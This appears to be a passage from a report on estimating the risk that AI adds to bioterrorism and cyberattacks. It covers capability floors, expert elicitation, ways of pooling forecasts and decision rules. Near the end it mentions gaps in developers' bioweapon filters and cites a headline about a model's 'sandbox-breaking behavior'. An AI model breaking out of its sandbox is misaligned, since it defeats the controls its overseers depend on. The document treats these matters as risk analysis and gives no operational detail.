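Anterola and colleagues wanted to use models like these to set a "floor", a level of AI ability at which every company would have to strengthen its safeguards.

The proposed floor for cyberattacks uses a cyber range with a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which no model released before 2026 had finished. In 2026, GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The floor applies once the lower end of a standard confidence interval for a model's completion rate, measured with a fixed computing budget, is above zero. This condition is meant to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the matter. But with the chosen interval, one success in any number of attempts meets it, so the rule would need a stricter threshold.

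They also estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year to worldwide cybercrime losses, starting from a baseline of about $500 billion a year. They call this figure illustrative. They chose most of the inputs themselves, counted no benefit from AI used in defence, and did not run a Monte Carlo simulation. However, the floor doesn't depend on the dollar figure, because anyone with the test network can check whether a model completes the attack.

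Anterola and colleagues could not set a similar floor for biology. They point out that the yearly number of sophisticated attacks is effectively zero, that nobody has observed the success rate for the whole chain, and that the death toll is hypothetical. Incident reports can correct a wrong cyber estimate, but a biological estimate can't be checked against attacks that haven't happened. They also found no biological test that covers the whole chain, has been independently validated and still leaves room for better models to score higher.

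Anterola and colleagues describe what a biological floor might look like. It could apply when simulations show that AI multiplies the chance of completing the whole chain by more than a set ratio, such as 2, with the gains concentrated at the hardest steps. The simulations would need estimates of uplift for each of those steps, which nobody has produced. Anthropic has used a ratio of 2 as a warning level in its trials of written protocols, where Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. Anterola and colleagues note that these trials were small and reported without confidence intervals. The 0.03 difference between Opus 4.5's score and the warning level could easily be due to chance.

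Righetti produced an estimate despite the same lack of data. The two approaches are compatible because the projects have different purposes. A government deciding how much to spend on preparedness can use a rough estimate and revise it later. A rule that obliges competing companies to act needs a trigger that outsiders can verify, and a ratio built from expert guesses doesn't provide one.

### The objection that it is all guesswork

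Critics of such models object that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks more precise than it is. If each of six inputs is wrong by a factor of 2, all in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 64. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 5 or 6. But one person's guesses may well share a bias. Fixed probabilities also don't account for attackers who adapt to defences.

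This objection is a good reason to report the result less precisely. An interval from 0.15% to 12.75% is too wide to support a figure like "1.05% a year", and "about 1%, possibly ten times more or less" would be more honest. But it is a weaker argument against building the model. A person who gives an overall probability without one is still guessing about intent, laboratory success and the other inputs, but nobody else can see those guesses. Because Righetti published his inputs, other people can find the mislabelled row, notice that his "expected" deaths are a median, and replace any number they dispute.

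A model also helps identify which guess matters most. The next table shows the risk when one input is set to either end of his 90% range and the others stay at their central values. The factor by which AI multiplies each input is unchanged from his main scenario.

| Input changed | Range | Yearly risk without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16% | 0.97 points |
| Intent, biology PhDs | 0.03 to 3 per million | 0.05% to 1.25% | 0.86 to 2.1 points |
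| Intent, science graduates | 0.003 to 0.3 per million | 0.13% to 0.44% | 0.38 to 6.9 points |
| Laboratory success, biology PhDs | 5% to 50% | 0.07% to 0.34% | 0.88 to 1.15 points |
| Number of science graduates | 10 to 40 million | 0.15% to 0.19% | 0.65 to 1.6 points |
| Escalation, all groups | 10% to 40% | 0.08% to 0.32% | 0.49 to 1.9 points |

Intent matters most in both columns, but for different people. The baseline risk depends mainly on how many biology PhDs would attempt an attack, while the risk that AI adds depends mainly on how many science graduates would, because AI changes their abilities most. An agency estimating the marginal risk of a new model would therefore learn more from studying the intent of graduates than that of PhDs, who account for most of the risk today.

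The inputs interact strongly in Righetti's sensitivity analysis. His median estimate is 2,000 deaths a year. It stays below 10,000 if science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if their rate of intent rises to 1 per million, about 33 times his central value. If both rise, it exceeds 100,000. A developer could therefore measure laboratory uplift accurately and still badly underestimate the risk if the same AI system also led more people to attempt an attack.

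The model also gives a rough estimate of how much a better trial would help. If the inputs are lognormal and independent, his ranges imply a 90% interval for the baseline risk from science graduates whose upper end is nearly 700 times its lower end. Knowing their laboratory success perfectly would reduce that ratio to a little over 200, and knowing their intent perfectly instead would reduce it to about 100. Trials are therefore worth running, but they would leave most of the uncertainty.

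## Asking experts for probabilities

In Righetti's model, the risk that AI adds depends most on how many science graduates would attempt an attack, but neither trials nor databases show that number. Assessors fill such gaps with expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities and ranges from people with relevant knowledge. Elicitation can't supply knowledge that nobody has, and if done carelessly, it can distort what the experts do know.

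### Choosing the panel

No single profession has expertise in every input. A virologist may know how often a laboratory procedure fails, while a terrorism researcher knows more about how plots begin. For its July 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, AI-biosecurity workshops and think tanks. Of these, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one or the other. The institute also recruited 22 superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The survey's expertise categories don't show how many of the experts had studied why people turn to terrorism.

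Panel members also tend to select themselves. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry about the subject more than their colleagues do. Suppose that half the specialists in a field put the yearly risk at 1% and the other half at 0.01%. If 60% of the first group accept an invitation but only 15% of the second do, the first group will make up four-fifths of the panel and the median answer will be 1%. Recruiting more people in the same way wouldn't help, but inviting known sceptics might, and so might asking everyone who declines for a single overall estimate.

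Righetti took some of these precautions with the 11 people who reviewed his model. He found the six experts through convenience sampling (asking people he could easily reach), but deliberately included some whose published views differed. They included Gary Ackerman, who studies unconventional weapons, and Kathleen Vogel, the critic of threat assessments mentioned earlier. The institute recommended the five superforecasters for the quality of their earlier answers, and Righetti did not know their views. He paid the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 for about five hours' work. Paying reviewers makes it easier to recruit people who don't already care about the subject.

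### Wording the questions

A good forecasting question has an answer that everyone will eventually accept. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey for the institute by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 people for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The question covered accidental releases as well as deliberate ones.

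A question about the combined risk of deliberate attacks and accidents can be resolved, but it can hide disagreement between forecasters. One forecaster might put attacks at 0.25% and accidents at 0.05%, while another puts attacks at 0.05% and accidents at 0.25%. Both would answer 0.3%, although their estimates for attacks differ fivefold. If AI doubled the risk of an attack and left the risk of accidents unchanged, it would add 0.25 percentage points of risk by the first forecaster's estimates and 0.05 by the second's. Asking about attacks and accidents separately would reveal the difference.

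Panellists can also misread a question. One of Righetti's reviewers did not know how to estimate operational success assuming the laboratory stage had succeeded, because the two seemed too closely linked. Another saw little difference between two of the AI systems in the scenarios. The mislabelled row in Righetti's results table shows how much wording can matter. Someone who thinks the authorities would stop 80% of attackers should enter 80% in a row for attackers stopped, but 20% in a row for attackers who get through.

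The organiser can catch some of these mistakes by asking a few people to restate each question in their own words before the survey begins. Simple checks will find others. For example, nobody should give a higher probability to an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths than to one with at least 10,000. Righetti alerted reviewers whose answers contained clear errors or inconsistencies and let them make corrections.

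Very small probabilities cause a different problem. A panellist may write "0.1%" to mean "very unlikely" and give the same answer whether the question concerns 10,000 deaths or 10 million. Righetti gave his reviewers familiar events for comparison:

| Event | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| A pandemic with about 100,000 deaths in a given year | 1 in 20 |
| A pandemic with about 30 million deaths in a given year | 1 in 100 |
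| A random American is a Harvard student | 1 in 15,000 |
| A random American is a neurosurgeon | 1 in 60,000 |
| Lightning strikes a given person in a given year | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With such a list, a panellist about to answer 0.001% can see that this means 1 in 100,000, and ask whether an epidemic started by an attacker is really less likely than a randomly chosen person being a neurosurgeon. Writing "1 in 10,000" and "1 in 100,000" also makes the tenfold difference easier to see than writing 0.01% and 0.001%.

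### What a conditional forecast means

In its first survey, the institute asked experts to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change under 13 assumptions about AI's abilities in early 2026, and under certain safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
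| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a demanding laboratory procedure | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening by companies that sell synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the superforecasters gave similar answers. The 95% confidence intervals in the institute's chart show how much the experts' medians might move if it surveyed another sample of similar experts, but not how much the experts disagree. In the later survey of 77 people, where the median was again 0.3%, a quarter of respondents answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more. Answers within the middle half of the group therefore differed by a factor of up to 200.

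A forecaster who hears that AI has passed a difficult test also learns that AI is advancing quickly, that design tools are probably improving too, and that the models of 2028 will be better still. The 1.5% can include the risk from these other advances, so the table doesn't show that matching the virologists would by itself cause 1.2 percentage points of extra risk.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case the risk in 2028 is 2%, and an 80% chance that it is slow, in which case the risk is 0.2%. A model passes the test 90% of the time if progress is fast and 10% of the time if it is slow, and the ability to pass has no effect on the risk. If a model passes, the probability of fast progress rises to

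(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%,

so the forecast should be 0.69 × 2% + 0.31 × 0.2%, or about 1.4%. If no model passes, the same calculation gives about 0.25%. The risk looks nearly six times as high after a pass, yet preventing the model from passing would have achieved nothing.

The survey results are a reason to suspect this effect. AI that enables half of all non-experts to do difficult laboratory work seems much closer to causing an epidemic than AI that scores well on a written test, yet the experts' median estimate was slightly lower for the laboratory work. They may have treated both results mainly as signs of general progress, and they may also have been unable to distinguish finely between such unfamiliar situations.

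Forecasts about safeguards need the same caution. In the table, safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds. But governments that have made screening mandatory may also have taken other precautions, or may have acted because of a frightening incident. The experts' forecast therefore doesn't directly estimate the effect of a screening law.

The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already met the forecast's condition in April 2025, matching the top virologists years earlier than most participants had expected. When Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel later that year, the median risk estimate was still 0.3%, rather than the conditional forecast of 1.5%. The panels were different, and some forecasters may not have known about o3's result. Those who did may have decided that the test was a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed in advance. An assessor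 shouldn't replace 0.3% with 1.5% just because a model has met the condition.

To estimate marginal risk, the assessor should ask a causal question: "If the developer withheld model M and everything else stayed the same, what would the yearly risk be?" The answer is harder to imagine than a test result, and nobody will observe both what happens if the model is released and what happens if it is withheld. But the question is about the decision the developer faces.

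### Ranges before best guesses

People who state a best guess first tend to stay close to it when asked for a range, so elicitors often ask for the lowest and highest plausible values first. In the model survey, Righetti's reviewers gave the 5th and 95th percentiles of each input. They thought the true value had a 5% chance of being below the first number and a 5% chance of being above the second. The software then fitted a curve between the two.

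*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by researchers at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, uses a four-part question from the IDEA protocol. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a percentage for their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence by making experts consider how they might be wrong in each direction and then say how much they trust their range.

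Experts state different levels of confidence in their ranges, so the organiser has to convert the ranges to a common level before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 0.3%, and the expert is 50% confident that the true value lies between 0.1% and 1%. A common method converts this to a 90% range by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/50, or 1.8. The upper limit becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.8, or about 1.6%, but the lower limit becomes 0.3 − 0.2 × 1.8, or −0.06%, which is impossible.

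Stretching the ratios instead avoids the problem. The lower limit is a third of the best guess, so the new lower limit is 0.3% × (1/3)^1.8, or about 0.04%. The upper limit becomes about 2.6%. This is still an approximation, and it would be better to show the expert the wider range and ask whether it seems right.

Even careful experts often give ranges that are too narrow. The best remedy is practice on questions with known answers, followed by feedback. An expert who sees that only half of their 90% ranges contained the truth has reason to widen the next ones. SaferAI's procedure includes simple exercises of this kind and has superforecasters question the experts' reasoning.

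### Sharing reasons and revising

The oldest widely used method for combining expert opinion is Delphi, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Panellists answer privately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, often several times. Anonymity stops a senior professor from dominating the group, but panellists who rely on written summaries are slow to notice when they have understood a question differently.

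The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. Experts first estimate alone, then discuss their answers as a group, and then make a second private estimate. The discussion is meant to help them clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and nobody has to agree at the end. Cooke's classical model relies less on discussion and gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

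| Method | Contact between panellists | Revision | Usual way of combining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written feedback | Several rounds | Median of the last round |
| IDEA | Group discussion | One second estimate, made privately | Average with equal weights |
| Cooke's classical model | Little or none needed | Not required | Average weighted by performance |

Experts' reasons can be more useful than their probabilities. Four of Righetti's reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely than others to turn to violence, while two argued the opposite. Five questioned whether operational success was a useful input to estimate. An assessor who saw only the final probabilities wouldn't know that the panel disagreed about these points, or which of them further research might settle.

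Forecasters who explain their estimates of biological risks might spread hazardous information. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament that Williams describes therefore kept questions about catastrophic and extinction risks from pathogens out of the main event. Forecasters answered those questions in separate surveys, without giving reasons. A smaller panel with security clearances could discuss more, but outsiders would be less able to check its reasoning.

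Agreement after a discussion is also weak evidence of accuracy. Parry and colleagues showed 65 of their forecasters the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, along with the group's earlier forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved much closer together. The forecasters may have been responding to the trial results, which were a good reason to change a forecast, or to other people's opinions, which may have been a worse one. Parry and colleagues could have separated the two effects by showing the results first, collecting new forecasts, and only then showing the group's earlier forecasts.

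### Informing a panel without anchoring it

Righetti gave his reviewers a draft that contained his evidence, his reasoning and his own estimates. This saved them from looking up facts such as how many people hold science degrees, but it may also have pulled their answers towards his. Participants in the institute's survey, by contrast, did not see any estimate from the researchers.

| | Righetti | Median of his six experts | Median of all 11 reviewers |
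|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk without advanced AI help | 0.15% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Yearly risk in his main AI scenario | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year without that help | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths a year in the AI scenario | 14,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |

The medians are close to Righetti's figures, given how uncertain the estimates are, but the similarity provides little independent support if his figures anchored the reviewers. They clearly did not copy him, though. The median expert thought AI would raise the number of people able to carry out the technical work to 350,000, compared with his 981,000, and some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

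Righetti's estimate of 0.15% broadly agrees with the median of 0.3% in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, but it is not independent confirmation. Righetti co-wrote the institute's study and used its data to choose several of his inputs, though he reports that he did not know the survey's median when he made his estimate.

SaferAI tested directly for anchoring by sending a cybersecurity expert 12 probability estimates to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person in a field with far more data than bioterrorism has. An expert can more easily spot a false estimate of how often an ordinary cyberattack succeeds than of how many biologists want to start an epidemic.

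A larger test would give half the panel a draft with an estimate of 0.15% and the other half the same draft with an estimate of 1.5%. If the two groups' median answers were 0.2% and 0.9% respectively, the panel would be relying heavily on the draft's estimate. The organiser would have to reveal the deception afterwards and collect new answers.

A simpler precaution is to share the evidence but withhold the conclusions until everyone has answered. Righetti did something similar on a small scale by asking reviewers for quick estimates, which took about ten minutes, before they read the evidence on each input. Comparing the quick estimates with the final answers would show how far the reviewers moved towards his figures, though some of the movement could be a sensible response to the evidence.

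### Weighting experts by their record

In Cooke's model, the organiser mixes the real questions with calibration questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn but the experts don't. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten such quantities and only five of the ranges contain the true value. If each range really had a 90% chance of containing the true value, five or fewer would do so only about once in 600 times, so the expert would receive very little weight. The model also gives more weight to experts with narrower ranges, so nobody can earn a high weight by answering "between 0% and 100%" every time.

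Testing experts with calibration questions works best when those questions resemble the real ones. Engineers can be tested on component failures before they estimate the risk to a power station, but there have been too few bioterrorist epidemics to provide similar questions. Questions about past plots may test memory of a database rather than judgment, and questions about virology don't test how well someone understands terrorists.

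The laboratory trial offered a rare opportunity, because forecasters could predict its results before anyone knew them. These are the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
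| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, with the biosecurity experts in between. The virologists may have forgotten how hard their daily work is for a beginner. But the study included only 17 virologists, and none of the differences tested between groups was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers at random, the same order appeared in just over 75% of cases, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

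Which group ranks higher also depends on whether the assessor needs a baseline success rate or the uplift ratio. The superforecasters were much closer on the completion rates, but the virologists' medians imply an uplift ratio of 1.3, which is closer to the actual 0.8 than the superforecasters' 2.0. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed.

Weighting answers by accuracy would not have settled how likely a human-caused outbreak is either. The 15 people who did best across 12 questions about the trial gave a median risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. The middle half of their answers still ran from 0.01% to about 0.7%, a factor of more than 70. People who agree about what novices can do in a laboratory may still disagree about how many people would want to misuse that ability.

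Calibration questions about intent would be more valuable, and governments may be able to supply them. An agency could ask a panel to estimate how many plots of a certain kind appear in the agency's private records, then score the answers without publishing the records. The records would omit undiscovered plots, but the questions would test how well experts judge intent, which laboratory trials can't do.

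### Pooling the answers

Suppose three experts put the yearly risk at 0.01%, 0.3% and 10%. Their arithmetic mean is (0.01 + 0.3 + 10)/3, or about 3.4%. The median is 0.3%, and the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 0.31%. The choice of rule changes the combined estimate about elevenfold.

The best rule for combining the three experts' probabilities depends partly on why they disagree. If each believes a different theory, one of the theories is right, and nobody can tell which, then the probability of an epidemic is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. If they are all interpreting the same evidence and each estimate is off by some random factor, equally likely to be too high or too low, the geometric mean is a better guess.

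Each rule also has a weakness. The highest answer contributes 97% of the arithmetic mean, so that mean would be badly wrong if the expert who gave it had misread the question. The geometric mean is vulnerable to very low answers. If the lowest answer were 0.000001% instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would fall from 0.31% to about 0.014%, while the arithmetic mean would barely change. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero. The median is safe from both kinds of outlier, but it ignores how far the other answers are from it.

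The mean and median can also differ widely in large panels. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares language models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers on a different catastrophic risk. The researchers' median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because some gave very high answers.

A median can also hide a split between two camps. If five panellists say 0.01% and four say 10%, the median is 0.01%. If one person moves from the first camp to the second, the median rises a thousandfold to 10%, while the arithmetic mean rises only from about 4.5% to 5.6%. Neither median describes the panel well. The remedy is to publish every answer, without names if necessary, and to ask each camp what evidence would change its mind.

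Medians cause further trouble when an assessor subtracts one from another to find the marginal risk. Consider three invented forecasters:

| | Without the AI tool | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| Second forecaster | 0.3% | 3.0% | 2.7 points |
| Third forecaster | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.1 points |
| Median | 0.3% | 2.1% | 0.1 points |

The two medians differ by 1.8 points, but the median increase is only 0.1. Arithmetic means don't have this problem, because the mean increase always equals the difference between the means. The institute's figures of 0.3% and 1.5% are medians, so the rise from one to the other doesn't show how much the typical expert raised their own estimate.

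The same effect may explain an oddity in Righetti's survey. Without advanced AI help, the experts' median estimates were 0.2% for the risk and 5,000 for expected deaths a year, which implies 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. In the AI scenario, the medians were 0.6% and 7,000, which implies only about 1.2 million. Probably no expert thought that AI would make epidemics half as deadly. The medians for different questions can come from different people, so they may be inconsistent with each other. Calculating each expert's increase before pooling the results avoids this problem.

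Pooling ranges needs as much care as pooling best guesses. Righetti reports the median of his reviewers' 5th percentiles and the median of their 95th percentiles. If the three experts at the start of this example gave ranges of 0.003–0.03%, 0.1–1% and 3–30%, his rule would return 0.1–1%, which is the middle expert's range. That range reflects how unsure a typical expert is but leaves out the disagreement between the experts.

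SaferAI's method includes both. Each run of its simulation picks one expert at random and uses that person's answers for every input. In the example, this would give a 90% range of about 0.005% to 20%, assuming lognormal distributions. That range is much less convenient for a decision-maker, but it more fairly describes a panel that disagrees this much. Using one person's answers throughout a run also avoids combining one expert's view of attackers with another's incompatible view of the laboratory.

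For estimating expected deaths, the arithmetic mean of the experts' answers is the natural choice once the organiser has checked the highest answers for mistakes. The median better describes typical opinion. Reporting both, along with the individual answers, shows readers how much the conclusion depends on a few people.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Elicitation is too slow to repeat for every new model. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) piloted a way to address this problem in cybersecurity. Experts used information from the benchmark Cybench to estimate probabilities. Murray and colleagues thought the method was promising but needed improvement.

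SaferAI's later methodology turns the idea into a full procedure. The researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose about five that cover the range. For each one, they ask the panel to imagine an AI model that solves that task and all the easier ones more than nine times out of ten, but usually fails at anything harder. The experts then estimate an input to the risk model, such as the chance that a certain type of attacker completes a certain step with the AI's help.

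Suppose the panel's answers for the five tasks are 10%, 12%, 20%, 35% and 50%. If a new model's limit falls halfway between the third and fourth tasks, the assessor can estimate about 27.5% without asking the panel again. This shortcut assumes that the tasks researchers find hard are also hard for models. It doesn't work well for a model that solves the hardest task but fails an easy one, or for a model that solves all five.

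Building the curve takes a lot of work. With 20 inputs, five levels of ability and four numbers for each answer, an expert would have to supply 400 numbers and then reconsider them after the discussion. SaferAI reports that one risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. To reduce this work, its researchers don't estimate uplift for steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, since AI can't improve those much.

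Few biology benchmarks suit this method. SaferAI avoids tests of many small questions, such as multiple-choice exams, and tests on which the best models already score close to the maximum. The Virology Capabilities Test fits poorly because it has hundreds of short questions.

Results from laboratory trials can serve the same purpose. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models. The panel's median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of novices completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% of those with language models did, and 1.3% if 50% did. Linear interpolation between the first two estimates gives a risk of about 0.5% for a success rate of 15%. These forecasts are also conditional, so the rise may partly reflect what the panel would infer about general AI progress from a better result. But the exercise connects the risk estimate to something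 researchers can measure.

SaferAI has also experimented with replacing the human panel with simulated experts. Its researchers used a language model to generate profiles of imaginary cybersecurity experts, had a model answer as each of five experts, and took the arithmetic mean of the answers. The simulated panel's estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks and changed sensibly when the researchers described stronger attackers or defences. They closely followed the trend and reasoning of one of two human groups. In another comparison, the simulated experts were considerably more pessimistic than humans about how useful a model would be if it had solved all of Cybench.

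Those tests cover cybersecurity, where there are many real attacks to learn from. A language model has no private knowledge of biological plots and may refuse to discuss them. Five profiles of the same model also share its training data and its mistakes, so they are closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts.

A panel of experts simulated with language models can seem much more certain than a human panel because its estimates vary less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90% of language models' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of AI researchers' estimates ranged from 0% to 70%. Newer models' estimates were even closer together than those of older models. Simulated experts could be a cheap way to find confusing questions before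 the real survey, but an assessor who used them to set the width of a credible interval would leave out most of the disagreement among human experts.

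## Deciding when the probabilities are disputed

In the survey of 77 forecasters, estimates of the yearly risk differed by a factor of up to 200 within the middle half of the group. Companies and governments have to act before anyone settles such disagreements. They can look for a policy that works tolerably well whoever is right, or calculate how likely the danger must be to justify a safeguard.

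### Scenario analysis

In scenario analysis, an assessor compares policies under a few contrasting futures instead of a single forecast. Here, the futures differ mainly in their assumptions about how much the AI tool helps in the laboratory, how many more people attempt an attack because of it, and how much of its help the safeguards block.

The table applies these assumptions to Righetti's model. "Small uplift" means AI multiplies everyone's laboratory success by 1.4, and "large uplift" means the gains in his main scenario. Intent either stays the same or rises tenfold among everyone without a biology PhD. The figures are the percentage points that AI adds to the yearly risk of an epidemic.

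| | No safeguards | Safeguards block 90% of AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Small uplift, same intent | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Small uplift, tenfold intent | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Large uplift, same intent | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Large uplift, tenfold intent | 4.55 | 0.79 |

Suppose a government would tolerate an added risk of up to 0.5 points a year. Release without safeguards exceeds that limit in every row except the first, and release with safeguards exceeds it only in the last row.

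Safeguards cut the added risk by 90% in the third row but only by about one-third in the second, where most of the danger comes from extra attempts rather than better chances of success. This could happen if an AI tool's reputation attracted people whom the tool then barely helped. Blocking all of the tool's help would still leave 0.37 points of added risk if those people tried anyway. Measures that work whatever prompted the attempt, such as disease surveillance and vaccine stockpiles, would do more in that case. An assessor who assumed that safeguards remove 90% of the added risk would miss this.

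### Robust decision making

Four scenarios may leave out the one that matters. Robust decision making, a method that Lempert, Popper and Bankes helped to develop at RAND, uses hundreds or thousands. It has five steps:

1. The parties list the policies, the outcomes they care about and the uncertain inputs. People who disagree about the probability of an attack can often agree on this list.
2. Analysts run every policy through a model under many combinations of inputs, without saying how likely each combination is.
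3. They look for the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. They change or combine policies to cover those failures, and compare the costs.
5. They test the new policies in the same way, and stop when the parties can accept the weaknesses that remain.

The third step is the most useful when people disagree. With large uplift and the same limit of 0.5 points, safeguards that block 90% of AI's help keep the added risk within the limit until intent rises about 6.4-fold. People who disagree about whether intent will double or rise fivefold therefore only have to decide whether it could rise more than sixfold.

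If the safeguards block only half of the help, the policy fails once intent roughly doubles, as Righetti assumes it does in his main scenario. The strength of the safeguards therefore needs as much scrutiny as intent does. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in Anthropic's protection, after which the company downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. The users were contractors, so the gap doesn't show that any attacker got help, but it is a good reason for an analyst to test a policy assuming weaker safeguards than the developer intends.

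The method's conclusions still depend on the range of inputs the analysts test. The safeguards look robust if the analysts let intent rise by up to fivefold, but fail if they allow a hundredfold rise. Leaving out the higher values means judging them very unlikely, so the method narrows the disagreement about probability but doesn't end it.

### Minimax regret

The minimax regret rule singles out one policy, which robust decision making doesn't always do. A policy's regret in a scenario is how much worse it performs than the best available policy for that scenario. The rule selects the policy whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

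The figures in the next table are all invented for illustration. Without safeguards, the model causes expected harm of zero, $20 billion or $200 billion a year. Safeguards cost $5 billion and prevent 80% of the harm. Withholding the model prevents all the harm but gives up $30 billion in benefits. Each cell gives the total cost in billions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Harmless | Moderate | Severe | Largest regret |
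|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 0 (0) | 20 (11) | 200 (170) | 170 |
| Release with safeguards | 5 (5) | 9 (0) | 45 (15) | 15 |
| Withhold | 30 (30) | 30 (21) | 30 (0) | 30 |

The rule leads to release with safeguards. A more cautious rule that minimizes the highest possible cost would lead to withholding, because withholding never costs more than $30 billion.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but ignoring them can lead to poor choices. Someone who gives the three scenarios probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% would expect release to cost $3.8 billion a year without safeguards and about $5.8 billion with them, but minimax regret would still select safeguards.

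The rule is also sensitive to extreme scenarios. If someone adds a fourth scenario with harm of $1,000 billion, safeguards have a regret of $175 billion there and the rule switches to withholding. This happens whether the new scenario has a chance of one in ten or one in a billion. Any scenario with harm above $275 billion would have the same effect. Whoever writes the list of scenarios can therefore determine the answer, so the parties should agree on the list before they calculate anything.

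### The break-even probability

A break-even calculation uses probability without requiring people to agree on how likely a scenario is. The assessor works out how likely it must be for a safeguard's expected benefits to cover its cost.

At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per life, the 12,000 expected deaths a year that AI adds in his main scenario are worth about $105 billion. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and removes half of the added risk. It saves $52.5 billion if the scenario holds and, to keep the calculation simple, nothing if it doesn't. The break-even probability is

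$1 billion / (0.5 × $105 billion) ≈ 1.9%.

The expert reviewers' medians rise by only 2,000 deaths a year, which raises the break-even probability to about 11%. That probability also depends on the dollar value assigned to a life. Righetti notes that lower values, such as $3 million, are defensible for deaths around the world.

| Added deaths a year | Break-even at $8.75 million per life | Break-even at $3 million per life |
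|---|---|---|
| 12,000 (Righetti) | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| 6,000 (medians of all 11 reviewers) | 3.8% | 11% |
| 2,000 (medians of the six experts) | 11% | 33% |

All of these death figures are differences between medians. Using the rough mean for Righetti's scenario, about 50,000 added deaths a year, would lower the break-even probability to about 0.5%.

The calculation can settle some disputes about whether to adopt a safeguard. If one person gives the scenario a 15% chance and another gives it 60%, both should support the $1 billion safeguard on any of the estimates in the $8.75 million column. If they instead gave it 1% and 5%, they would reach opposite conclusions on Righetti's estimate, but they would at least know which probability they needed to argue about.

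The result also depends on how much of the added risk the safeguard removes. If an equally capable model is already available without such a safeguard, it might remove only 5% instead of half. The break-even probability on Righetti's figures would then be 19%.

The $1 billion cost doesn't yet include any harm to research. If the safeguard also delayed medical advances that would have saved 1,000 lives a year, valuing each life at $8.75 million would add $8.75 billion to the cost. The break-even probability would then rise to about 19% on Righetti's figures. On the experts' medians, the safeguard wouldn't be worthwhile even if the scenario were certain.

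Nobody has measured this loss well, but developers' changes to their filters suggest that it can be substantial. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. If so, the extra blocks hindered researchers without adding much protection. Outsiders can't check this from the number of blocks alone, because they would also need to know what share of dangerous requests the filters still catch.

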